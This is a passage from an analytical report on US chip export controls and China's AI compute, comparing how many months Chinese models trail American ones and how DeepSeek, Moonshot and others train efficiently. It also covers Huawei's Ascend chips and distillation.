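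This restriction could work faster than any of the others because it can take away chips that Chinese developers are already using. Data centres that served them before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the value of cloud deals the rule has already delayed or cancelled at $12.58 billion. Nanos and colleagues report that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put related loans on hold.

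It is too early to say how much will get past the rule. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. BIS will decide on licences case by case, so a more lenient policy could reopen much of the market without a change to the rule.

### The dispute over selling chips to China

Supporters of strict controls point to the size of China's chip shortage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. With those chips, Chinese developers could build some of the world's largest data centres and get closer to the leading American models.

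The figure of three million chips may be too high. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow up to 1 million. That would still be more than Huawei's entire output for 2026, and would add about half as much compute as China had at the end of 2025.

CFR also argues that Huawei wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates only if Huawei has no foreign or slower memory. With all its sources of memory, Huawei's output is already about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, so a hundredfold increase, though out of reach, would put it well ahead.

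Opponents of strict controls think the controls will shut American companies out of the Chinese market and help Huawei replace them. Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would profit from looser controls, but part of the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips, they will find the faults in its software and help fix them, which will make the chips more attractive to everyone else.

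Epoch AI considers this effect plausible but says it is only beginning. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports more progress, with Chinese chips already running popular models and developers starting to train on them. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American restrictions. That is hard to believe, because the leading Chinese chipmaker's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

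Memory currently limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese companies want more compute than they can get, so Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes even if they can also buy Nvidia's H200s. Allowing Nvidia sales would therefore add to China's compute without taking much away from Huawei, at least while memory limits its output. The longer-term effect on software is more serious. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, so sales would probably delay the work of making Huawei's chips easy to use.

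Beijing's behaviour weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. It held back H200s that Washington had approved, while its own companies were short of compute. A government willing to do that will support Huawei whatever the United States sells. But the same policy makes sales less dangerous than CFR fears, because China may let in far fewer than 3 million chips.

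The lost revenue is fairly small for Nvidia. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its latest quarter equals about 7% of the $33.8 billion it earned from data-centre computing chips in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and a smaller share of what it earns now. As long as HBM is scarce, Nvidia could also use the same memory in newer chips for customers elsewhere, so giving up a sale to China doesn't necessarily reduce its revenue.

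## How close Chinese developers have come with fewer chips

The export controls are a rough test of how much chips matter. China has many capable AI researchers, but according to Epoch AI, only about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone there since 2022, while 72% has gone to the United States. If everyone used the same methods, and these became three times as efficient each year, a country with a seventh of the United States' compute would be almost two years behind it. On most measures, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind.

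The experiment is imperfect because chips aren't the only difference. Chinese developers can learn from American models, and they have much less money. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Even if Z.ai had been free to buy any chip, it couldn't have paid a cloud bill like OpenAI's, which was $16.3 billion that year.

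### Measuring the lag in months

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to measure the lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking lag is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because the other kind requires a forecast.

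Even the backward-looking lag is usually a range, because new models come out months apart and rarely have equal scores. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, had a preliminary score of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. The forward-looking lag was longer, with scaling01 projecting that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release.

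Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. CAISI jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, then finds the American model with the closest overall score. It found GLM-5.2, from June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Two months earlier, it had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

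Several studies measure hacking ability, usually comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. In Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026), which used a version of Epoch AI's index for hacking, the newer GLM-5.3 matched in October the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's October model comparable to an Anthropic model from June.

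| Measure | Models that trail | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| scaling01, from Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
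| scaling01, from Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | About 4 months |

AISI had measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag therefore shrank in the first half of 2026, and AISI thinks it has stayed about the same since then.

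### Why some reports found almost no gap

In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, compared that 6% gap with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, a state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

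On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 in September. That gap was only 3% of Fable 5's score, but it equalled about four months of progress.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. When CAISI ran SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the unpublished test is probably a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

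The gap between the best American and Chinese models widened in the autumn. On Artificial Analysis's index, it grew from 4 points in January to 18 in December, and no Chinese model remained in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Artificial Analysis gave more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks over that period, so the January and December figures aren't fully comparable. But 6 of the 18 points came in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

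The gap in points can grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because American models have been improving faster than before. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, so a developer exactly five months behind would have trailed by almost 12 points in November. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, the same lag would have meant a gap of about 6 points.

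### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model made with few chips. Josephson credits three methods.

V3 is a mixture of experts that has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Training it on a token therefore takes about an eleventh of the arithmetic needed for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. The unused parameters still take up memory, and the chips have to exchange more data to get each token to the right experts.

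DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory, the information the model stores about every earlier token while it writes an answer. V3 stores a short summary and reconstructs the details as needed. DeepSeek introduced this method in its previous model, V2, which it reported needed 93% less of this memory than an older DeepSeek model. With that reduction, a chip can hold about 14 times as much text in the same memory, which mainly lowers the cost of serving customers.

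The third method was to do most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number needs and doubles a chip's peak speed. The saving in practice is smaller, because DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision to avoid rounding errors, which can spoil a training run.

Josephson gives 2.79 million chip-hours for V3's final run, on H800s, and 30.8 million for Llama 3's, on H100s. That is an 11-fold difference, the same as the difference in arithmetic:

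V3: (3.4 × 10^24) ÷ (2.79 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip

Llama 3: (3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (30.8 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip

DeepSeek got no more useful arithmetic from each chip than Meta did, so its saving in training came from needing less arithmetic. Using 8-bit numbers probably just made up for the H800's slower connections between chips and the extra traffic between the model's experts.

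At $2 per chip-hour, V3's final run cost $5.6 million, the figure that alarmed investors in January 2025. That figure left out earlier experiments, data, salaries and the price of buying the chips. Final runs made up 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it would have spent $25 million to $45 million on compute to develop V3. That is still far less than the roughly $350 million that OpenAI probably spent on the final run for GPT-4.5.

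Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, links DeepSeek's skill to its team's background in quantitative trading, where engineers learn to get the most out of hardware. According to iFeng's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), Lee also said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice.

### What Chinese developers get from the same compute

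Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a broader comparison:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
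| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 nearly six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. If methods improve 3-fold a year, progress over that time explains only a 1.7-fold reduction in compute, and even at 10-fold a year, it explains only a 3-fold reduction.

Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other and used nearly the same amount of training compute. Qwen3 scored 5 points higher, but the error ranges overlap, and OpenAI may not have used its best methods for a model it gave away. Epoch AI also labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Still, these results don't suggest that Chinese developers get less from a given amount of training compute.

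Training models of this size doesn't require many chips. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 2,000 H800s could do the arithmetic for training Kimi K2.5 in about 100 days. The export controls have never kept a large Chinese company from having that many.

### The latest models

Chinese developers have since built much larger models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Moonshot AI kept the same base for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) calls its most capable open-weight model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

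MiniMax-M4 was the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in December, scoring 47 points compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was already clearly behind Kimi K3 in July. DeepSeek followed V4 with V4.1 Flash, which now runs partly on Huawei chips.

Chinese models are also no longer always cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's summer tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 15 points higher. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer, which takes up chips that Chinese developers can't easily replace.

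### Help from American models and chips

Good algorithms may not be the main reason the gap is small. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate abilities that China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. They consider distillation the most important of the American sources to examine, because it plausibly has a large effect and American companies could do something about it.

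**Distillation** lets a follower train its model on a stronger model's answers instead of finding good answers itself. The follower can also use the stronger model to grade its model's attempts. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale copying of this kind to Chinese labs, but nobody outside those labs knows how much it helped. Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for well-known tests or the fact that following is easier than leading.

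Hacking skills may be harder to copy from American models than other skills, because their developers try to stop them from giving dangerous answers. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models on hacking tasks. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the weakness. But three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, even though Moonshot had reduced the Kimi model's ability to write working exploits. More reinforcement learning on the same base model was apparently enough to remove much of the weakness.

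Distillation also can't easily explain Kimi K3's lead in front-end coding. Claude Fable 5, one of the models it beat, had come out only 37 days earlier, which left little time to copy it.

Published research helps developers who are behind avoid dead ends. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning training worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. But DeepSeek publishes its methods in more detail than OpenAI does, so American developers benefit too. Published research can explain why Chinese developers aren't years behind, but it doesn't give them an advantage over their American rivals.

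Chips from before the controls certainly mattered for V3. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which were legal to buy until 2023 and match the H100 in peak arithmetic speed. V3 therefore shows how much a developer can do with a small number of chips when those chips are good.

**Chips rented abroad** may have mattered more for recent models, but developers rarely reveal where they train, so nobody can say how many of the models above depended on them.

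### Where the shortage hurts

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) likewise says that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

The clearest effect of having fewer chips is that Chinese developers can run fewer experiments. Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen team at the time, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation. Alibaba is rich, so a lack of money is a less likely explanation for its shortage than for Z.ai's.

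New models may also arrive later. DeepSeek's V4 came 16 months after V3, and the company lost some of that time on a failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek also released several improved versions of V3 during those 16 months, and better chips might have shortened the wait only partly.

DeepSeek's lower off-peak prices are weak evidence of a chip shortage on their own. They shift demand to hours when the company has chips to spare, but other companies offer similar discounts for ordinary commercial reasons. DeepSeek's decision to serve customers with chips much less powerful than Nvidia's is better evidence.

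### Training and serving on Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial customer traffic for V4.1 Flash, and published the inference code it uses on them. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over two hours averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then appeared at about 138 tokens per second. Most of the input had already been processed and stored, so answers began sooner than they would have for new text.

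These speeds are good for customers, but they don't show how many customers each chip can serve. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that an Ascend 950DT handles 33% as much input as an unnamed competing chip and produces 42% as much output. DeepSeek therefore needs two and a half to three Ascends to replace one of the competing chips.

The Ascend also brings in less revenue. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, it earns 118 yuan an hour and the comparison system earns 318, according to CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026). These figures are income, so the lower one is worse, although CFi.CN calls it a cost advantage for Huawei. If the comparison system is Nvidia's B300, which costs about twice as much as the Ascend, Huawei's chip earns about a quarter less per dollar spent on it.

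Even so, Ascends can help DeepSeek train better models by serving customers, which frees Nvidia chips for research. Huawei's chips suit this work because faulty or slow chips do less harm in inference than in training. Shan and Patel find that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specifications, so the company sells the weaker ones in several slower versions.

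There is much less evidence that Huawei's chips can train a frontier model. The best-known attempt, DeepSeek's R2 run, failed. DeepSeek has since adapted more of its software to Huawei's chips, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They argue that the companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek can't get enough chips from other suppliers.

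### Did algorithms close the gap, or do chips keep it open?

According to one reading, algorithms have made up for most of China's hardware disadvantage. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. If methods improve 3-fold a year and both companies have the same ones, that difference equals more than three years of progress. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Compute estimates for individual models also suggest that Chinese developers use their compute very efficiently.

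The other reading is that the lag persists because of hardware. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and in its data to the end of 2025, Chinese models were never less than four months behind. In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't yet released their newest and largest models. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index widened once they had. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

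Both readings can be right because they explain different parts of the gap. Efficient methods, with an unknown amount of help from distillation, probably explain why Chinese developers are months behind instead of years. Having fewer chips is a good explanation for why they haven't caught up, but smaller budgets would produce much the same lag.

The new limits on renting chips abroad could help to tell these explanations apart. Some Chinese developers will lose many rented chips after February 2027, while others own most of theirs, but all of them face the same obstacles to copying American models. Models trained after the deadline should begin to appear in the second half of 2027. If the developers that lose the most chips fall behind their Chinese rivals from then on, hardware is limiting their progress. If they keep up, better methods are making up for the loss. Beijing could make the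 reverse test possible by admitting the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Chinese developers trained on those chips and still lagged American models by as much as before, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation for the lag.
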